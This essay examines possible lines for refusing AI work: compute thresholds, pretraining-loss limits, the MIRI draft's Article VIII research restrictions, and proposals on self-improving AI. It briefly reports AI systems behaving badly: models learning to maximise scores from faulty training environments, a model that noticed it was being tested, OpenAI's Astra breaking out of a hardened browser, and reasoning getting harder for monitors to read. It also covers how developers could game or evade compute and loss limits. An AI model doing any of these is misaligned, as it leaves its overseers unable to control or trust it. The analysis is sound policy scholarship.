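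In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on large training runs. They wrote the draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building AI much smarter than people. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would postpone such systems, possibly for decades. They set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because they think a limit set too high would be far worse than one set too low. Companies had already released two models whose training exceeded the limits, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The draft would also restrict some kinds of research, since better methods would otherwise undermine the limits.

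Its numbers are easier to picture with a small cluster of 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At its rated speed an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10^16:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Real runs seldom reach half the rated speed, so both would take at least twice as long. A developer who wanted to complete 10^26 FLOP in three months, at 40% of the rated speed, would need about 32,000 of these chips. The chips are expensive, few companies make them, and a building full of them uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues therefore think governments could find the chips and check what they are being used for.

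### Why a fixed number suits a refuser

A compute threshold is the closest thing AI has to Kaplow's 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. The engineer who sets up a training run can calculate its compute from the size of the model and the amount of text. Nobody has to agree that the model will be dangerous, or argue about whether it would "significantly" help an amateur. The numbers in the laws are also round and well known, so researchers at rival companies might settle on 10^26 operations without speaking to one another.

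The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect guide to the harm it could do, because it doesn't show what the model learned. A huge training run on weather records would exceed the limit, while a small model for designing toxins would not. Computation was a reasonable guide for general-purpose language models at first, since capability rose steadily with computation within each family of models, as Ruan and colleagues had found. But developers get more capability from the same computation as their methods improve.

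### How the number decays

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take, after t years:

C(t) = 10^26 ÷ g^t

Researchers' estimates of g range from about three to about six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave the higher figure. Epoch AI makes such estimates by combining the trend in models' scores with records of how much computation the models took, then estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from computation and how much from better software.

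| | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

To keep refusing the same capability, a researcher would have to cut her limit to about a ninth in two years if efficiency gains were threefold a year, and to a thirty-sixth if they were sixfold. If she left it at 10^26, then after two years at the faster rate she could end up working within the limit on a model that would have taken 36 times as much computation when she made her promise. She could promise to lower the limit every year, but she would have to guess the rate. After three years, a limit based on threefold gains would be eight times as high as one based on sixfold gains.

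The same gains would weaken the draft agreement's limits. The 16 chips would need two years to complete a 10^24 run today, but after two years of sixfold annual gains they could match that run in about three weeks at their rated speed. Scher and colleagues admit that models trained at their limit will become more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement takes effect. They would let governments lower the thresholds later.

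Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each token makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If most progress is like that, a small hidden cluster would gain less than the table suggests, and a low compute limit would become outdated more slowly than a high one.

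A threshold of 10^26 FLOP no longer captures every model that advances the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's computation had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own pace.

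An Anthropic researcher who had committed not to work on runs above 10^26 could thus have worked on most of the year's Claude models without breaking that commitment. One reader replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong said that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may still have exceeded the figure. According to backslashN, Anthropic has said that the totals include post-training, so the company did not get under the line by leaving that stage out.

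IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the Californian law. He expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also said that reliance on 10^26 had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules.

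In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives algorithms a smaller role. He describes progress as driven at a high level by computing power, and new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make along the way. Kaplan himself calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the two views are compatible if laboratories need a lot of it to find the methods that later reduce the computation each run needs. In that case, a limit on a company's total computation might slow algorithmic progress, while a limit on single runs would still let it use the same chips for thousands of small experiments.

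### Ways under the line

A company can also stay under a compute threshold without any new discovery. It could stop a run just short of the limit and call the next stage a separate project. The Californian law deals with this by counting later training of the same model toward the total. It is harder to decide how to treat several specialist models that are each trained separately below the limit and then used together.

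Reinforcement learning makes the count less certain, because a model uses computation to write attempts as well as to learn from them. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights makes 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 coding exercises, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Writing these 10^11 tokens takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per weight for each token. Training on all of them takes another 6 × 10^22. The total, 8 × 10^22, is just under the draft agreement's cap on post-training. Counting only the training would give a figure a quarter lower, and ten times as many exercises would exceed the cap on either count. Reasoning models also use extra computation every time they answer a question, which no limit on training covers.

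In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities, but 6 × N × D for the small model doesn't include the computation used to train the large one. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text written by GPT-4 models, which helps explain how such a small run could match GPT-4. A ban on new runs above 10^24 would therefore still let developers distil the larger models that already exist, unless it also covered distillation.

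An engineer setting up a training run knows its size but can't check whether engineers at other companies are keeping to the same limit, because laboratories usually keep their training computation secret from competitors. Outsiders who estimated Anthropic's figures for a living got them wrong, and McCandlish said that Anthropic's disclosure had a downside. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the problem that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies, and proposes that they publish how they divide up their computation.

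### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage of training instead of the effort that went into it. Researchers take text that the model has never seen and look at the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms over all D tokens of the test text:

loss = −(1/D) × Σ ln p

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, so loss is the same as log-perplexity. In this example the perplexity is 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A good predictor also makes a good compressor, because a program can store likely tokens in very few bits and use longer codes for unlikely ones.

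A limit on loss avoids the main reason compute thresholds become outdated. If somebody finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the computation, a limit of 10^26 FLOP lets a much stronger model through, but a limit on loss still stops the run at the same point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who preferred loss to computation as a measure for that reason.

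Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that progress in compression is the thing to track, because he thinks modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. He published the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's private code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these losses for METR. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

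He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not claim to know what they will be. He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He did not set the first limit, but each would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He finds that reading the chain of thought is becoming less reliable.

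There may be little time to fix it. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. At the rate Cotra and Denain found, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. They proposed that laboratories agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) and gave Pachocki's perplexity measure as the suggested yardstick.

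### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's losses in return, and gave three reasons not to make loss the limit.

His first point is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. 机器之心 reproduces the figures he used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
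|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was considerably more capable. The comparison doesn't depend on Anthropic's scoring, since Epoch AI scores the same models at about 128, 142, 147 and 137. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also points to the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

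Models can become more capable for years while hardly improving at predicting text. Mowshowitz notes that the text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, their Epoch AI score rose from 126 to 152. A researcher who responded to the 2023 open letter by refusing to work on any model that predicted text clearly better than GPT-4 would have had to avoid GPT-4.5, but could have worked on almost everything else OpenAI released in those years.

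The second objection is that a company could raise its model's measured loss without making its products worse. It could end the run with a different schedule for adjusting the weights, train partly towards another objective, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. To score badly on a capability index, by contrast, it would have to sell a weaker model or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite measured loss, but could still be extremely capable. Because perplexity is at least a number, they still find it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

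Kaplan's third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers a more dangerous way to make progress. They would probably use smaller and cheaper models, and might even slip ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to maximize its score by any means available. He links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

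He supports this with audit scores for four Claude models that went through post-training together, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. The evidence is thin because there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour. Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Anthropic also has an interest in avoiding a limit on loss, because its models' loss has fallen quickly since the spring of 2026.

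Evidence also supports OpenAI's opposite worry. Models with better pretraining can do more without writing their reasoning down, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan concedes this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster, and this may depend on how carefully a company builds its practice environments.

His counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds measurements of a model's capability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would examine models before release. He also supports a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. These measures would give a better picture of danger than one number, but a researcher would again get most of this information after she had done her work.

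### How much a limit on loss would slow things down

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise while loss stands still, but not how fast it usually does. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for models whose weights anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model underneath each one on the same recent texts. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

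capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c gives the yearly improvement among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave the same way, which he is unsure about. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would have more money and staff for everything else, and the share might rise. He adds that half speed might still be worth having and could even be the right speed.

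Larsen and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion, that a simple freeze on loss for the next few months would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. Zach Stein-Perlman is more critical in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He points out that a company that kept to the limit would go on accumulating better methods, which could all be used at once when the limit lifted or somebody stole them. He would rather cap computation.

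### Refusing by loss value

A researcher who read the published figures and promised to stop at a loss of 0.68 would immediately have a problem. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude model, of March 2023, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. By those numbers, every Claude model released is far past a limit that OpenAI's best models have not yet reached.

Part of the explanation, according to Davidmanheim, is that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word. Suppose one company's software divides a document into 1,300 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.90 per token. Another company's software divides it into 1,800 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.65. The second model looks much better, but both have a total loss of 1,170, so they predict the document equally well.

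Dividing by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. Ivanov adjusted the results for the open models, and he could also run all of those models on the same text. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can do that with those companies' models. The companies would need a shared test text that no model had trained on, and a trusted person to run the test. The choice of text might not matter much, because Ivanov got much the same answer with web pages, computer code and a mixture.

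A line based on a model's loss is quite usable inside one company. An OpenAI employee could promise to stop work on any model whose loss on the company's existing code test falls below 0.70. People who manage a pretraining run monitor its loss constantly and can usually forecast the final value from smaller runs, so she could find out whether a model would cross the line before the run ended, and probably before it began. She would have to name the test in case her employer changed it. She could not expect someone at Anthropic to stop at the same point, and her promise would not cover anything that reinforcement learning later added to a model whose loss stayed above 0.70.

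### The five researchers and the size of the run

A compute threshold is most useful to the engineer who speeds up training code, because he can see how large each run is. His work keeps idle chips busy, so a run finishes sooner but uses the same number of FLOP. A colleague who invents a method that needs half as many FLOP can bring a forbidden run under the limit without making the model any weaker. The engineer could refuse to help with particular runs above 10^26 FLOP, but he would still have to decide whether maintaining code that every run uses counts as helping.

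Most of these lines would hardly affect the person who builds practice tasks. Her exercises don't change pretraining loss, and her employer would probably want more of them if loss were limited. A limit on total FLOP applies to her work only if it includes post-training. Only the draft agreement's separate cap of 10^23 applies directly to her job, and to apply it she would have to ask how many attempts at each exercise the company planned to make.

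The evaluator has no reason to refuse work because of a run's size, since he measures models that other people have trained. But a sharp fall in loss is a sign that he needs to prepare harder tests, and when a model below the legal threshold performs as well as one above it, his results are evidence that the threshold is out of date.

The alignment researcher can usually stay below the proposed limits by working on small models or making modest changes to existing ones. This does little to resolve her dilemma, because a method that needs little compute can still make a model much more useful. If a limit on loss pushed companies towards reinforcement learning, they would have a greater need for a method that keeps models honest during such training, and would also gain more from it commercially.

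The protein scientist would need a different number. His model predicts amino acids, so a loss limit set on text or code doesn't apply to it, and 10^26 FLOP is far above anything in his field. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP. The draft agreement would ban new training at roughly that level, unless governments made an exception for such models. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. He could easily apply that figure, but it would treat a run on enzymes from soil bacteria the same as a run on viruses that infect people.

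## Lines drawn around kinds of research

A limit on the size of training runs becomes outdated as researchers find ways to get more out of the same computation. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore restricts research as well as large runs. Its Article VIII is the most explicit attempt so far to specify which AI research people should not do. No government has adopted it, but a researcher could still use it to decide which work to refuse.

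### What Article VIII restricts

The article covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues list four categories:

| Restricted research | An example | What the researcher has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods for training general-purpose AI | A network design that learns more from the same computation | Whether it would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
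| Training methods that escape monitoring | Software that trains one model on small clusters in several cities | Whether it would allow superintelligence outside monitored buildings, or aims to get under the limits |
| Better manufacturing of AI chips | A new way to etch smaller circuits | Whether the method matters for AI chips |
| Better design of AI chips | A chip that does more arithmetic per watt | Whether the chip is an AI chip, and whether it is better |

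A chip designer could apply this without much trouble because engineers routinely measure a chip's speed and power use, although Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from others. An engineer whose manager wants a training run split up so that inspectors won't notice it could also recognize the work as restricted by its purpose, as under the weapons treaties. But most AI researchers neither design chips nor hide training runs. They would have to rely on the restriction on training methods, which is the vaguest of the four.

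Work on a specific application is exempt as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to encourage such work, including drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort all restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it and let the division review it. Banned research would have to stop, and each country would punish anyone who continued it. The draft contains no criterion for telling the two apart. Someone working on a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, could not tell from the article whether her work was controlled or banned.

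She could ask the division, though, which would answer researchers' questions and redraw both boundaries as the field changed. Each member country would send it a representative. In an emergency, the director of the agreement's technical body could change the definition of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agreed to keep it.

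### Why the draft covers research at all

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here because capability comes from both computation and methods, so if only one were limited, capability could still increase through the other.

Scher and colleagues worry partly about steady progress. If methods improve threefold a year, then within two years the largest group of chips that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two. Eventually an ordinary home computer could train a dangerous model. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

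They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in one step. Another such jump might come with little warning. Someone might also develop a quite different approach to AI that needs few chips, or no specialized ones.

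Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, had already looked for evidence that limits on computation would not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 training improvements used by the developers of two leading open models. Barnett added up the computation behind the experiments in each original paper. If a government had capped researchers at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, about half of the improvements would still have been possible. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett's totals are too low because they leave out unpublished failures, but researchers under a cap would also have used their chips more carefully.

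*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that a cap on computation would do more than this. It attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help mainly in large runs. If future progress is similar, people confined to small runs might not notice the best new methods, because a method that is excellent at scale can look ordinary in a small experiment.

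This weakens the argument from steady progress more than the argument from jumps. The draft would still allow runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, which is plenty to show the transformer's advantage.

Governments have little experience monitoring research on algorithms. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that improved methods would get around limits on computation, but notes that such monitoring is not yet widespread, largely because it is politically and practically difficult.

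### Three adverbs and an adjective

The restriction on training methods depends on the words "materially", "significantly", "dramatically" and "general".

A researcher can't judge whether research materially advances toward superintelligence without some idea of how to build it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody has built one, so nobody knows which of today's projects leads to it. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem for training runs by treating any unauthorized run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. They can't apply the same rule to research, because it has no numerical limit.

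"Significantly" and "dramatically" have no numerical thresholds either. Gundlach and colleagues tested a series of standard improvements on small models and found that most of them reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, so the inventor of each could honestly have called it insignificant. Officials could not work out the combined effect by multiplying the individual savings, because in the study that predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, while the actual reduction was 7.9-fold.

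An official would also have to decide what to compare a new method with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of models that use only part of their weights for each token. If developers keep training such models in ever larger runs, the models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to the networks used before the transformer, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. An official could thus find rapid progress or none in the same series of models, depending on the comparison.

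The draft never defines "general". MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists scientific discovery and medical diagnosis among the narrow applications that would remain legal. But a system that could make discoveries in any science would be one of the most general anyone could build.

Scher and colleagues also describe the ban differently in different places. In their notes on Article VIII, it has to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". When they announced the draft, they wrote that it would in effect halt all work on the frontier of general capabilities. A method that made training 10% cheaper would fall under the notes but hardly under the article, since a 10% saving is not dramatic. Two researchers who had promised to respect the MIRI draft could therefore disagree about whether most of their daily work was allowed.

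### Would it have stopped the transformer?

The transformer is a good test because everyone now knows how much it mattered. Before 2017, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Each step has to wait for the one before, so a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once spends much of its time waiting. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced the running summary with a calculation that compares all the words with one another at once:

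attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists for the whole sentence. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for how much each word matters to each of the others. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. The network then represents each word as a weighted average of the values. Nothing in the formula is specific to translation or language.

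Vaswani and colleagues nevertheless presented the transformer mainly as a translation method. An official applying Article VIII to their paper would have had good reasons to exempt it. Translation is a specific application, and the group had not trained a general-purpose system. Barnett estimates that all the paper's experiments together used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which the draft requires monitoring. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in about 11 hours at its rated speed.

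A stricter official would have found reasons to object. The smaller of the two main transformer models translated from English to German better than the best earlier system, with about 1/23 of the computation, and the official could easily have called that dramatic. Vaswani and colleagues had also tried the design on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and reported that it generalized well. They planned to extend it to images, audio and video. But they could have left the parsing and the plans out of the paper without changing the method. The official would also have struggled to stop the transformer without stopping rival designs that did not change the field. Several other groups were trying to make translation networks less sequential, and one of their designs had used less computation on German than the larger transformer did.

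The figure of 7.2 that Scher and colleagues use was not available in 2017. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) derived it from a statistical comparison of 103 transformers with 127 other models, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The saving is hard to estimate partly because it depends on the size of the run. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and recurrent networks side by side, the transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. They estimate 77-fold for the larger runs of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352-fold for those of 2023. The last figure is uncertain because their largest transformer had only 29 million weights. But the trend suggests that the smaller an official's test, the more harmless the transformer would have looked.

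The exemption would probably have let the transformer through. It doesn't strictly apply, because the transformer did advance general capabilities, but that became clear only after other people had built on it. As a second barrier, the draft restricts training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Officials could have kept the transformer out of those larger runs while they studied it, but the paper would already have been public.

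### Lines around systems, abilities and techniques

Other proposals avoid having to predict where a piece of research will lead. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, starts from the finished system. Aguirre, a physicist, thinks the danger lies in combining three properties, and he illustrates each with systems that have it and systems that don't:

| Property | Meaning | Systems that have it | Systems that lack it |
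|---|---|---|---|
| Strong autonomy | Carries out many-step tasks or complex actions without much human oversight | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Strong generality | Does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero (a game-playing program) | AlphaFold (which predicts protein shapes), self-driving cars |
| Strong intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

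Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer could freely train a system with one of the properties, but would have to register before training a system with two and get a safety plan approved before training one with all three. The proposal would ban training outright only if it used more than 10^27 FLOP or if the system would run at more than 10^20 FLOP a second, and the ban would last until countries agreed to lift the cap.

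His examples are more useful to a researcher than the adverbs in Article VIII because she can compare her own project with them, but they leave some cases unclear. MuZero counts as general, although its developers trained it separately on each game. The definition of autonomy also includes systems that somebody could easily make autonomous, which may cover any capable model that a customer can connect to a scaffold.

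The main difficulty is that companies have arguably crossed the line already. Agents that run a scientist's experiments day and night, as O'Brien's do, are general, work largely on their own and match experts at a good deal of programming. In early 2025, Aguirre could still describe full AGI as theoretical. A researcher who adopted his combination then as her line for refusing work might now have to refuse most work on frontier agents. He may want that, but it makes the line much harder to keep than it was.

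*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed prohibiting particular abilities, including the ability to break out of the environment that confines an AI system. Such an ability is easier to recognize than generality, and a researcher could refuse a project that aimed at it, but hardly any project does. OpenAI's Astra broke out of a hardened browser during a test of its hacking skills, most of which are also useful for finding and repairing flaws. A list of abilities is therefore still a capability line, with the usual drawback that the researcher learns the result only after doing the work.

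A narrower option is to refuse a single technique. Some researchers have asked developers to keep a model's chain of thought in ordinary language, which monitors can read, and to avoid designs that reason in internal numbers nobody can read. An engineer and his colleagues would know whether he was building such a design, and they could all adopt the same rule without first agreeing about superintelligence.

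Like the proposed line at the mirror ribosome, a rule against making a model's reasoning unreadable picks out a recognizable step toward something worse. But it would do nothing to slow the growth of capabilities. A company could also keep the reasoning readable while training the model in ways that made the text a less reliable guide to what the model was doing, so an engineer might follow the rule strictly and still lose the protection it was meant to provide. If unreadable reasoning turned out to be much cheaper, his employer would have a strong motive to ask him to give up the rule.

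### What governments put on their lists

Governments that want to control technology usually list it. In 2020 China added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including software that recommends content by analysing data about users. American export controls also use a list, and they generally exempt technology that has been published.

A company can look up its product on a list like this before it acts, and whether a paper is public is a question of fact. But the controls apply to what leaves the country, and a researcher can spend her career on listed technologies without exporting anything. Exempting published work makes sense for an export rule, because there is little point in withholding what everyone can read. It would be strange for someone who wanted to avoid spreading dangerous methods, since the rule would have exempted the transformer on the day its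 inventors published it.

The United States took the opposite approach to nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on making nuclear fuel and using it for power, unless officials decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for Article VIII.

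In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine, which treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it is created, violates freedom of speech.

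The nuclear rule works as a line mainly because a physicist can tell that a calculation concerns atomic weapons, and few people outside government need to do such calculations. Congress still had to loosen the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build power stations. A similar law restricting all data about the training of general-purpose AI would cover the everyday work of a large industry from the start.

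Encryption may be a closer comparison because, like AI, it is software with both military and commercial uses. American export rules treated it as a weapon, and Scher and colleagues report that this held back its private development until 1996. The definition was clear enough, but it didn't last once ordinary businesses needed the technology.

### Somebody to ask

A vague standard can become usable when somebody has the authority to interpret it. "Reasonable care" is hardly more precise than "materially advance", but drivers and insurers mostly know what it means because courts have been deciding cases about it for generations.

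The Research Controls division could do this faster than a court, because it would answer questions before anyone had broken the law. It would also serve far fewer people than a court does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. After a few hundred published rulings, a newcomer could probably find one about a project like hers. The division could also correct its mistakes. If it had cleared the transformer in 2017, it could have restricted follow-up work as soon as the results on other tasks appeared.

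Interpretation has its own drawbacks. A researcher who asks about a new method has to describe it, possibly to officials from a rival country. Rulings made for security reasons may have to stay secret, in which case they are useful only to the person who asked. Under the emergency power, work that was legal one day might also be restricted the next. That is reasonable for a government facing a sudden advance, but it makes it harder for researchers to know beforehand where the line is.

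For people who refuse on their own, the more basic problem is that the division doesn't exist. Each would have to decide alone what "significantly" means, under pressure from an employer who would prefer a generous reading. This is the kind of elastic rule Franck warned about. One person might stop at a 20% saving and another at a tenfold one, and both could believe they were keeping the same promise.

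A panel of respected AI researchers could publish opinions on hypothetical projects, much as bar associations in the United States publish opinions on whether particular conduct would violate a lawyer's professional duties. Researchers who refuse work would then at least have some shared examples. But employees often can't disclose the details of a real project, and the panel would have no power to obtain them, so it couldn't say much about the cases that matter most.

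I would expect the first category in Article VIII to work reasonably well inside an agreement and badly outside one.

### What the five researchers would have to refuse

An engineer who speeds up training code does the kind of work Barnett counted among his 36 improvements. This work lets a company do more training with the same chips, so the draft aims to cover it. But a 10% saving is neither dramatic nor significant under the wording of Article VIII, so each of the engineer's tasks would be allowed, even if twenty-two of them together cut the cost of training tenfold. Without a ruling, he could confidently refuse only unusual requests, such as writing code to spread a training run across hidden sites.

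The builder of practice tasks has a stronger reason to think the article covers her, because her exercises train a general-purpose model to complete long tasks. Her employer could reply that repairing software is a specific application. Aguirre's three properties make her position clearer, because a model that is already general and matches experts lacks only autonomy, which her exercises are meant to supply.

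The evaluator does not improve training methods, so his work is mostly permitted. He should be careful with the scaffolds he builds to bring out a model's abilities, because Scher and colleagues also want to stop progress on ways of running a finished model, and a good scaffold for testing would also be a good scaffold for a product.

Article VIII contains no exemption for alignment research, although the agreement is meant to allow time for it. The alignment researcher's method makes a general-purpose model more capable, as training from human feedback did. If the increase is significant, her work is restricted, and she would have to hope the division classed it as controlled rather than banned. Acting alone, she would have to write her own exemption, and her employer could then use it to justify almost any work that made a model more obedient.

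The protein scientist has the clearest answer, because the draft explicitly permits drug discovery and Aguirre lists AlphaFold as a system without generality. He would need to reconsider only if he invented a new network design that might also work on text. But his work is permitted because his model is narrow, and a narrow model can still help somebody design a toxin.

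## Lines drawn at AI that builds AI

During 2026, AI companies and their critics both turned their attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI), a narrower target than the research covered by Article VIII of the MIRI draft. In RSI, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Each better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner.

### How it became the favoured line

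In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the industry two reasons to slow down. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, and the other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation. He thought this process, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

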